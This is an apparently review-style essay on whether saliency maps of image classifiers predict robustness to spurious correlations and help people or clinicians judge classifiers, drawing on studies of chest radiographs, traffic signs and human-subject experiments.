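Reviewers often assume that a sound classifier's saliency map highlights the object, and that a bright background indicates a learned spurious correlation. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual interpretation. If it is right, the models whose maps overlap most with the object should also perform best on images from a new hospital or with new scenery. Researchers can test this by measuring both for the same models.

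### Scoring the overlap

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). If $S$ is the set of highest-scoring pixels in the map and $G$ is the set of pixels inside the object mask, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}.$$

Suppose the mask contains 100 pixels and the reviewer keeps the map's 100 highest-scoring pixels. If 60 of those kept pixels lie inside the mask, the two sets together cover 140 pixels, so the IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43.

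A map can have a low IoU without highlighting any of the background. If a dog's mask covers 100 pixels and the map highlights only 20 of them, all on the face, the IoU is 0.2. *Shared Interest* (2021) therefore adds two scores. Saliency coverage is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the mask, which is 1 in this example. Ground truth coverage is the share of the mask that the map highlights, which is 0.2.

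The IoU expected by chance also depends on the size of the mask. If the mask covers a share $q$ of the image and the reviewer keeps as many pixels as the mask contains, random placement gives an IoU of about $q/(2-q)$. That is 0.05 for a mask covering a tenth of the image and 0.33 for one covering half, so scores from tasks with masks of different sizes aren't comparable. Random starting weights also affect the score. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) reports that overlap with experts' markings on chest radiographs varied substantially between training runs that differed only in those weights.

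### Crosses and chest radiographs

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected overlap and performance to rise together. They trained the same kind of network in six ways, five of which use masks to discourage it from relying on the rest of the image:

- Ordinary training uses no masks.
- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
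- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal values for the full image and for the shuffled version.
- Adversarial training also makes these internal values similar, by training the network to fool a second network that tries to tell them apart.
- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise gradients outside the mask.

ActDiff, for example, adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

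$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2,$$

where $o$ stands for the internal values and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the simplest task, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. Every training image also contained a small box, in the bottom left corner for one cross and in the bottom right for two. The researchers swapped the corners in the test images. Ordinary networks had learned to use the box, so they ranked every pair of test images the wrong way round and got an AUC of 0, where guessing would get 0.5. Across all the trained networks, those whose saliency maps overlapped more with the crosses tended to have a higher AUC, as the rule predicts.

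For the other two tasks, Viviano and colleagues used real chest radiographs. In one, networks had to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in images from two sources. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from a Spanish collection, PadChest, and 10% from the NIH. In the test set, these shares were reversed. In the other task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the researchers reversed a correlation with the direction of the X-ray beam in the same way. These are the average results of ten networks per method, with overlap measured on Integrated Gradients maps:

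| Training method | Cardiomegaly AUC | Cardiomegaly IoU | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The pneumonia results for ActDiff contradict the rule most clearly. The AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The researchers kept as many highlighted pixels as the mask contained, so the share of them inside the mask fell from about 10% to about 4%. Overlap also fell when measured with input gradients (0.10 to 0.08) and occlusion (0.08 to 0.04). When measured with input gradients, GradMask had the highest overlap, at 0.17, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing.

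For cardiomegaly, the correlation between the six AUCs and the six overlaps in the table is about 0.5, compared with −0.1 for pneumonia. Six averages are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, and Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship in either task when they plotted every network separately. The cardiomegaly mask was also just a circle that excluded the edges of the image, so a high overlap with it doesn't mean that the map centred on the heart.

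One explanation for such results is that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to something similar outside it. In the crosses task, the networks trained with masks never saw the box intact in training. They classified the test images well, but their maps still highlighted the box. In the pneumonia task, the direction of the beam affects the whole image, so no mask could exclude the shortcut.

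A comparison that Viviano and colleagues don't emphasise supports the rule. They also trained ordinary networks on data without the spurious correlations. For cardiomegaly, these networks had an AUC of 0.93 and an overlap of 0.42, compared with 0.70 and 0.33 for the ordinary networks in the table. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.76 and 0.10, compared with 0.20 and 0.05. Overlap may therefore help show whether an ordinarily trained network has learned a shortcut. However, the test sets contained different mixes of images, which could account for part of the difference.

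ActDiff's improvement also depended on choosing the strength of its penalty with a validation set in which the correlation was already reversed. When the researchers fixed the strength at 1 and gave the validation set the same correlation as the training set, ActDiff's AUC for pneumonia was 0.33, against 0.37 for ordinary training. A developer without cases that break the correlation could not count on the improvement. The 0.68 result is still a valid counterexample to the rule, because the network did better in a new setting while its maps moved off the mask.

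### Traffic signs with and without their usual surroundings

Sielemann and colleagues rendered six sets of traffic-sign images, with 82 kinds of German sign and 500 training and 600 test images of each. In three sets, every sign appeared in its most likely surroundings, so wildlife warnings stood in the countryside and warnings about children in towns. In the other three, the surroundings were random. Within each group of three, the sets differed only in how much the camera angle varied.

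The researchers trained three networks on each set: ConvNeXt-Small, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the older ResNet50. Instead of IoU, they measured the share of a map's positive scores that fell on the sign. They used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that covers up blocks of the image. These are the results for signs seen from the front:

| Network and training surroundings | Share on sign, Kernel SHAP | Share on sign, Grad-CAM | Accuracy, likely surroundings | Accuracy, random surroundings |
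|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, random | 0.66 | 0.55 | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Small, likely | 0.63 | 0.59 | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, random | 0.64 | 0.82 | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, likely | 0.62 | 0.69 | 99.86% | 99.75% |
| ResNet50, random | 0.74 | 0.92 | 99.81% | 99.77% |
| ResNet50, likely | 0.73 | 0.90 | 99.83% | 99.74% |

Training with likely surroundings usually lowered the share of the saliency map that fell on the sign. Across all three camera settings, it did so in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The same networks were more accurate than their counterparts when the test images also showed likely surroundings, so using the background helped them there. When the test images showed random surroundings, it mostly made them less accurate. Sielemann and colleagues found the advantage in likely surroundings statistically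 significant, but it is tiny, between five and ten of 49,200 test images according to the table.

ResNet50 had the highest share on the sign with both attribution methods but the lowest accuracy in both kinds of surroundings. A reviewer who chose the network with the best-centred maps would therefore have chosen the least accurate one. Some of the difference in the maps may come from how the methods behave on different architectures, but a reviewer who sees only the maps can't separate that from differences in what the networks learned.

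Attention just outside a sign can be legitimate, because a network can only detect an edge by comparing the two sides. Take a classifier that subtracts a pixel just outside the sign from a pixel just inside it:

$$f(x) = x_{\text{in}} - x_{\text{out}}.$$

The gradients are 1 and −1, so a map of their magnitudes puts half of the total outside the mask, even though the classifier responds only to the sign's outline. The outline is useful evidence because a triangular one rules out all the round and rectangular signs.

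To test whether shape mattered, Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, where recognising the outline doesn't help to tell signs apart. For ConvNeXt-Small, the Kernel SHAP share on the sign rose from 0.58 to 0.66 for triangular signs, from 0.65 to 0.69 for circular ones and from 0.72 to 0.75 for rectangular ones. The increase for triangular signs was about twice the effect of randomising the surroundings. These networks also had only 25 kinds of sign to distinguish, so shape may not explain the whole increase. Camera angle had no clear effect on the maps.

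### The case for the rule

Some evidence suggests that moving a model's attention onto the object improves its performance in new settings. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes ALIGN, which trains a classifier so that its saliency matches regions that a second component has learned to treat as relevant. After training on the LabelMe photograph collection, the classifier was 96.63% accurate on a different collection, Caltech101, compared with 91.92% for the strongest alternative. According to *Divisive Decisions* (2025), earlier methods that guide saliency during training also improved the detection of synthetic faces in unfamiliar kinds of images.

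Penalizing saliency during training can change a network in many ways, so the better accuracy need not come from the maps' new position. ActDiff improved pneumonia detection without moving the maps onto the mask. These results are a good reason to try such training methods, but they don't show that a reviewer can predict a finished model's performance from its overlap score.

A defender of the rule can also argue that the radiograph experiments didn't test it fairly, because the masks may have left out relevant evidence. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on PadChest images and tested them on NIH images. For cardiomegaly, networks trained on full images had an AUC of 0.72, while networks trained only on the area inside an outline of the lungs, which excludes the heart, had 0.58. Networks trained on a rectangle around the lungs, with the heart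 included, reached 0.67. The test used full images, which were unfamiliar to the networks trained on cut-outs, so the missing heart probably isn't the only reason for the low score. Even an accurate mask can be slightly too tight. Hinns and Martens widened theirs by two pixels because maps tend to peak at the edges of objects.

Background can also help a classifier in a new setting if it still correlates with the label there. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that cropping the training images to the lungs didn't improve performance and made it marginally worse on patients from British hospitals. The paper suggests that cropping removed shortcuts such as annotations, and notes that the area outside the lungs can also contain signs of a patient's general health. But two of the models did marginally better on international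 data after cropping.

Finally, the samples were small and the shifts were extreme. Viviano and colleagues trained on 5,542 images for cardiomegaly and 2,696 for pneumonia, and few hospitals would see a correlation change from 90% to 10%. They acknowledge these limits and call for tests in other settings before anyone draws strong conclusions.

The traffic-sign study answers the objection about small samples and extreme shifts, at least outside medicine, because each training set had 41,000 images and the surroundings became random instead of reversed. Badly drawn outlines can't explain its results either, since the software that rendered the signs also produced the masks. But the masks can still be too narrow, because even an exact outline leaves out the strip of background that makes the edge visible. The study's results also support the defender's point that background can be useful, but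 that point favours models that use the background, which the rule would reject.

### Radiographs from three hospital systems

A larger medical study compares hospitals as they are, without an engineered correlation. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH radiographs and tested them on other NIH images, on images from Stanford and on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. Their score corrects for the size of the mask, which in this case covers the lungs, heart and nearby areas:

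$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}.$$

A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. If 80% of the total falls in a region that covers half the image, the score is 1.6.

For DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings that the researchers could compare at Stanford, and for four of ten in Hanoi. They did not become more concentrated for any finding at either site. Average AUC, counting only findings that both sites had labelled, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues attribute the rise to more reliable labels in Hanoi, so the network may not have performed better there. Either way, the change in the maps did not predict whether measured performance would rise or fall.

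The study's main question was whether the score identifies individual errors. A correct finding reported by DenseNet-121 had a higher score than a wrong one with probability 0.484 at the NIH and 0.487 at Stanford, about the same as guessing. The probability was 0.618 in Hanoi, but much of that difference came from which diseases the network reported there and how often it was wrong about each. The network's confidence distinguished correct findings from wrong ones better than the score did at all three sites. A false alarm about pneumonia is usually a response to something in the chest that looks like pneumonia, so its map falls in the right region too.

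### As a pass or fail test

A saliency map centred on the object is not enough to approve a model. In the traffic-sign study, the share of Kernel SHAP attribution on the sign was 0.73 for ResNet50 trained with likely surroundings and 0.66 for ConvNeXt-Small trained with random surroundings. Any threshold that passes ConvNeXt-Small, which was trained without the background correlation, also passes ResNet50, which was trained with it. In the pneumonia table, choosing the networks with the highest overlap would select those with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.49 over those with 0.68.

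The model may also rely on a misleading feature of the object itself. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma from cut-outs of the optic disc, which doctors examine for the disease. When they slightly enlarged only the glaucoma patients' cut-outs, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0, which suggests that the networks responded to disc size, though size alone doesn't indicate glaucoma. Cutting the disc out against black probably made its size easier to use than it would be in a full image, but a map centred on the disc would look correct in both cases. Adding noise to the object and the background separately, as in the foreground-sensitivity tests, measures a model's dependence on each more directly than a saliency map does.

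An off-object map is not enough to reject a model either. Rejecting models on that basis would have ruled out the ActDiff networks for pneumonia, which had the best AUC of the six methods even though about 96% of their highlighted pixels were outside the mask. An off-object map is stronger evidence against a model when it highlights something compact that the reviewer can name and expects to change, like the box in the crosses task. Brightness around a warning triangle is harder to judge because it may come from the outline, which is the same everywhere, or from the woodland behind it, which won't be there in a town. Pasting the sign onto a street scene would help separate the two.

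## Experiments in which people judge classifiers from maps

Ribeiro and colleagues' husky and wolf experiment is the best-known evidence that saliency maps help people reject a bad classifier. They trained one deliberately, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

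The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no maps. Eight of the answers were correct. The other two photographs broke the correlation, and the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

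| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned snow only after they had seen the maps. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have a cause other than LIME. The experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without maps. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially since the researchers had just asked them how the classifier worked. The classifier's two errors were also a strong hint that it relied on snow. Before seeing any maps, 12 students had already mentioned snow and 17 did not trust the classifier.

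Every student judged the same bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept trusting a sound one. A student who distrusted any classifier after seeing a map would have seemed as perceptive as one who understood the problem.

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues included a better model, but the models classified text rather than images. The researchers compared their classifier for posts about atheism and Christianity with one trained on the same posts after they had removed, by hand, many of the words that don't generalise. The original classifier was more accurate on ordinary test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each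 version of the experiment had 100 participants, who saw at most six words for each of six documents. Participants were good at picking the better classifier in every version, and did best when an algorithm had chosen documents that covered a wide range of important words.

This is good evidence that explanations can help people choose between two models. But the task was easier than reviewing an image classifier. An explanation of a text classifier shows the word itself, so participants didn't have to work out what a bright patch represented. They could also compare the worse model with a better one, which someone reviewing a single classifier usually can't do.

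### Dog classifiers for sale

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The participants looked at photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the classifier's prediction and a saliency map. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. One of the classifiers had no fault, one relied on the background, and others had different faults. These are the median ratings for three of them:

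| Classifier | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants did not convincingly reject the classifier that relied on the background. Its ratings were more spread out than those of the other faulty classifiers, and some participants recommended it. Yet for each type of map, most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some evidently noticed the problem but did not consider it serious enough to reject the classifier.

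The medians are somewhat more favourable to the maps than this conclusion suggests. With gradients and SmoothGrad, the background-reliant classifier had a median two points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, both had a median of 3. But all the participants saw maps, so the two-point difference could have come from the predictions next to the maps rather than from the maps themselves.

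For the other faults, participants relied mainly on the predictions. Someone who knows dogs doesn't need a map to see that a classifier has called a beagle a pug. A shortcut is harder to notice from the predictions because they are mostly correct on images that resemble the training data. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might use maps more in tasks they know nothing about, where they can't check the labels.

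### The effect of a warning

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added the missing control group. Of its 200 participants, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the others. Participants again judged dog-breed classifiers, this time rating whether they would recommend them for deployment.

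Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, concept activation scores for features defined in advance, or a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
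| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, with or without a warning. Those who saw only predictions gave it a median of 4. The difference was statistically significant only among participants who had not been warned. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores gave it a median below the middle of the scale.

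With a median of 3, at least half the ratings were 3 or higher and at least half were 3 or lower, so the decision to deploy the model depends on the rating required. If a hospital deploys a model unless the reviewer gives it a 1 or a 2, at least half of these participants would have let the shortcut model through. If it requires a 4 or a 5, at least half would have blocked it. But the sound model also had a median of 3 among participants who saw influential training images, so at least half of them would have blocked the sound model under the stricter rule.

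The median also doesn't show how much reviewers disagree. It is 3 if all five reviewers give a 3, and also if they give 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. In the first case no reviewer has an opinion either way, while in the second the decision depends on which reviewer the hospital asks.

The warning did little to help participants detect the shortcut. The shortcut model's median rating stayed the same in three of the four groups, while the sound model's fell from 4 to 3 in the group that saw only predictions and in the group that saw concept scores. After the warning, participants who saw only predictions rated the sound model below the shortcut model. Without evidence about the particular model, people who are warned may become more cautious about the wrong one.

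Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept scores worked, and only with a warning, which is correct if success means a rating that clearly rejects the shortcut model. SmoothGrad and the concept scores did equally well on a more lenient test, whether people rate the shortcut model below the sound one. With either method, the shortcut model's median rating was one point lower, with or without the warning. With predictions alone, the medians were equal without the warning, and the shortcut model's was higher with it. The maps therefore seem to have given participants some useful information, though not enough for a firm rejection. However, a one-point gap between medians on a five-point scale is a coarse measure and could come from a few participants choosing the neighbouring number.

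The warning probably helped participants more with concept scores than with maps because each score is labeled with the name of its concept. A participant who has heard about spurious signals can look for a concept that shouldn't matter and read its score. With a map, the participant still has to find the suspicious region, identify what is in it and judge whether it is bright enough to matter.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

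Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured understanding this way in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, which reports experiments with 1,150 participants and three kinds of task. The usefulness of the maps varied widely between tasks. They helped with a biased classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, but not with a classifier trained on ImageNet.

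The husky task is unusually favourable to this measure. If a classifier follows one simple rule, such as answering "wolf" whenever there is snow, a person who has discovered the rule can predict nearly all of its answers. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes and combines many features. A person who knows that it responded to a dog's ears in one picture can't tell from that whether the ears will outweigh the other features in the next.

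*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment that compared separate groups of participants to measure the effect of maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps helped people learn about some specific image features to which the network was sensitive, but were of very limited help in predicting its output for new images. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the network uses a watermark may not need to predict its outputs, so these results are less discouraging for shortcut detection than for understanding in general.

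Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three kinds of saliency map in a study of 166 participants, most of them graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw only one kind of map, either Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of twelve ImageNet classes, they looked at three pictures with maps and estimated what percentage of the pictures in that class the network labelled correctly. They also predicted which of six more pictures it would label correctly.

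| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than LIME users and Guided Backpropagation users did. Their predictions about single pictures were significantly better than those of LIME users, but not significantly better than those of Guided Backpropagation users. The study had no group without maps, so it ranks the maps but can't show that any of them helped.

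The predictions about single pictures were poor in absolute terms. Networks of this family label roughly three quarters of ImageNet pictures correctly, so if the pictures in the study were typical, someone who ignored the maps and marked every picture as correct would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time. Yet after reading the instructions and completing two examples, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate classifiers.

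Kares and colleagues also tested whether mathematical measures of map quality could replace such experiments. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven measures, but the participants who saw its maps did not do best, and its maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomized. Within each group, the researchers also checked whether participants estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored better. They did for some measures, but for others they estimated it worse.

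The most promising measure was the share of the map that falls inside a box around the object. For Grad-CAM, an increase of ten percentage points in this share was associated with estimates of the network's accuracy that were about 1.4 points closer to the true value. But the experiment had only twelve classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. If most people guess about 80% for every class, their error will be small for classes on which the network is about 80% accurate, whatever the maps show. If the maps for those classes happen to centre on the object, the measure will seem to predict how well people understand the network.

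### Deciding whether a label is right

In some experiments, people judge one label at a time. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants a picture with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw only this information, while others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. About half the participants judged labels for general ImageNet pictures, and the other half judged labels for dog breeds.

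One of the heatmaps served as a control. It came from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture and has no connection to the network whose label the participants were judging. The other two came from Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence in its label. These are the average percentages of correct judgements:

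| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people who saw Grad-CAM maps did no better than people who saw a heatmap that contains no information about the network. People who saw similar training images did significantly better than both groups. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar training images did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. Similar training images let people compare the classified image with other examples. If the network labels a bird a lorikeet and the three lorikeets shown beside it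 are quite different in colour from that bird, the label is probably wrong. With two similar dog breeds, the same comparison can make a wrong label look right.

These percentages come from a deliberately difficult set of pictures. The network labeled a third of them correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match ordinary ImageNet pictures, people who saw only the network's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with any of the three heatmaps did about two to four percentage points better. One of the three was the heatmap of conspicuous objects, so at least some of this gain didn't depend on learning how the network had reached its label.

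Experience with saliency maps doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a smaller test with researchers in machine learning and computer vision, five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and six who used similar training images were right 76.7% of the time. With only eleven people, this difference could be due to chance, but the experts who used Grad-CAM did no better than lay participants had.

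Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people judged labels more accurately when the map overlapped more with the object. They used three measures of overlap, including intersection over union. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, these measures correlated weakly with people's accuracy (0.15 to 0.22), in the same direction as the Grad-CAM result of Kares and colleagues, who also used ImageNet pictures. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of pictures, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Overlap with the object is therefore not a dependable substitute for testing people.

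*HIVE* (2021) describes experiments with nearly 1,000 participants that tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to explain their own predictions. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and weren't distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Kares and colleagues report that Grad-CAM users in these experiments still did better than chance, so the maps evidently gave them some information, but not enough to rely on.

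### Why a higher trust rating is not a better judgement

An explanation that makes people accept more labels can improve their results even if they have learned nothing about which labels are wrong. Let $p$ be the share of labels that are right, $a$ the share of right labels that a person accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong labels that the person accepts. The share of correct decisions is

$$D = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b).$$

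If maps raise both $a$ and $b$ by the same amount $d$, then $D$ changes by

$$\Delta D = (2p - 1)\,d.$$

If maps make an operator accept right and wrong labels more often by the same amount, the share of correct decisions rises whenever the classifier is right more than half the time. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and an operator accepts 80% of its right labels and 40% of its wrong ones. The operator then makes correct decisions in 76% of cases. If maps raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, this increases to 82%, but the operator catches fewer errors, accepting 50% of the wrong labels instead of 40%. If those errors are missed tumours, the harm from accepting more of them outweighs the six-point gain in correct decisions.

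With a classifier that is right only a third of the time, the same increase in acceptance lowers the share of correct decisions by about three points. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, so the classifier's accuracy may partly explain why Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation looked better on ordinary ImageNet pictures than on the deliberately difficult set. People who saw the heatmap of conspicuous objects rejected more labels, however, so its gain must have another explanation.

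A trust rating can't distinguish an increase in $a$ from an increase in $b$, and it usually measures neither. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, for instance, 65 graduate students rated gradient maps for 20 small images from two standard datasets. The maps came from three networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a filter that smooths the feature maps inside the network. The students did not know which map came from which network.

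| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, clothing pictures | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, clothing pictures | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

The students gave the ordinary network the lowest trust ratings, although it was about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered pictures. In their comments, they called its maps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better. Nothing suggests that they were considering attacks, though their ranking would make sense for someone who expects attackers to tamper with the images, because the ordinary network almost always fails then.

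These ratings are useful if the aim is to produce maps that people like. They don't show whether the students could tell which network would make more mistakes. To test that, the researchers could have asked the students to choose a network for a particular use and compared their choices with the networks' performance.

Trust ratings may also stay the same when understanding changes. In the study by Kares and colleagues, average trust in the classifier was about 3.2 out of 5 in all three groups, although Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy best. Kares and colleagues also cite a review in which only about half of the studies found that explanations raised trust compared with no explanations or randomly generated ones.

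### Why the results differ

The shortcut in the husky experiment was easy to see and name. LIME maps show whole patches of the photograph, so the students saw pieces of snow rather than scattered bright pixels. Other maps are harder to read. Nguyen and colleagues left gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP out of their main study because a pilot suggested the maps were too noisy to be useful. Poor legibility may also be why people in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues gave the same median rating to the sound and background-reliant classifiers when shown Integrated Gradients maps. A shortcut such as blur or colour would be even harder to recognise.

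The choice of pictures also helped the students. Snow appeared in half of the ten photographs, and two of the ten broke the correlation. A reviewer who samples pictures at random may see neither the spurious feature nor an exception to the correlation. If a hospital tag appears in 2% of radiographs, ten randomly chosen ones will contain no tag 82% of the time. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues advise reviewers who want to confirm a shortcut to use images that contain it and compute the maps for the class that went with it in training. Reviewers can do this only if they already suspect the shortcut. If a tag went with "pre-puberty" in training, a map computed for "post-puberty" on a tagged radiograph may not highlight the tag.

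The question researchers ask can also alert participants to a possible problem. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students how the classifier told the animals apart, which invites people to look for an odd feature. The quality testers were asked whether they would recommend a product, so they could notice a strange map and still decide that mostly correct predictions mattered more. This may be one reason nearly all the students named the snow, while the testers gave mixed verdicts on the classifier that relied on backgrounds. But the studies also used different classifiers, maps and participants, so we can't tell from them how much the question contributed.

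Judging a whole classifier is a different task from judging one label. A reviewer can discover a shortcut by comparing maps, for example by noticing that they highlight the snow in one wolf picture after another, but a reviewer judging one label has no such series to compare. When a network mistakes one breed of dog for another, it may well have relied on the dog's pixels, and its map will then resemble the map for a correct label. Nguyen and colleagues found that when dog pictures had adversarial changes, adding a heatmap tended to make people agree with the wrong breed.

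## Studies of clinicians who see maps beside the AI's advice

Clinicians who see a saliency map beside an AI's diagnosis also judge one label at a time, but they know the subject and have other evidence about the patient. They are probably the most studied professional operators of image classifiers, partly because hospitals keep images of patients whose diagnosis is known, so researchers can show clinicians the same cases with and without AI and count the errors. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of people in healthcare working with AI. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis, and 67 of those compared people's performance with and without AI.

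The US Food and Drug Administration wants developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This assumes that clinicians can recognise bad advice from the accompanying explanation.

### Judging a patient rather than a model

A reviewer who discovers a shortcut can reject the model for every patient, but a clinician has to decide about one patient, and a diagnosis can be right even if the model reached it for a bad reason. For example, a model that reports pneumonia in everyone over 80 is right about those who have it.

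Bayes' rule shows what the clinician should do with such advice. If $D$ means that the patient has the disease and $A$ that the model reports it, then

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(\text{not } D \mid A)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(A \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

In an invented example, a clinician examines an 85-year-old and estimates a 30% probability of pneumonia. A sound model predicts pneumonia in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so its likelihood ratio is 4 and a prediction of pneumonia raises the probability to 63%. A model that responds only to age predicts pneumonia in every 85-year-old, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%. If a map shows that the model is responding to age, the clinician should ignore the advice and return to 30%, but has no reason to go lower.

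A map can help in this way only if the location it highlights is related to whether the advice is informative. Chapagai and colleagues found almost no such relationship at two of three sites, so an attentive clinician may have little to notice.

Maps might also do harm by making wrong advice more convincing. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanations can make biased decisions look normal and create "a dangerous illusion of objectivity". Clinicians already accept wrong advice without maps. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes overreliance, or accepting an AI's decisions without proper checks, as the most common error in studies of people making decisions with AI. Whether maps reduce or worsen this problem depends on how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

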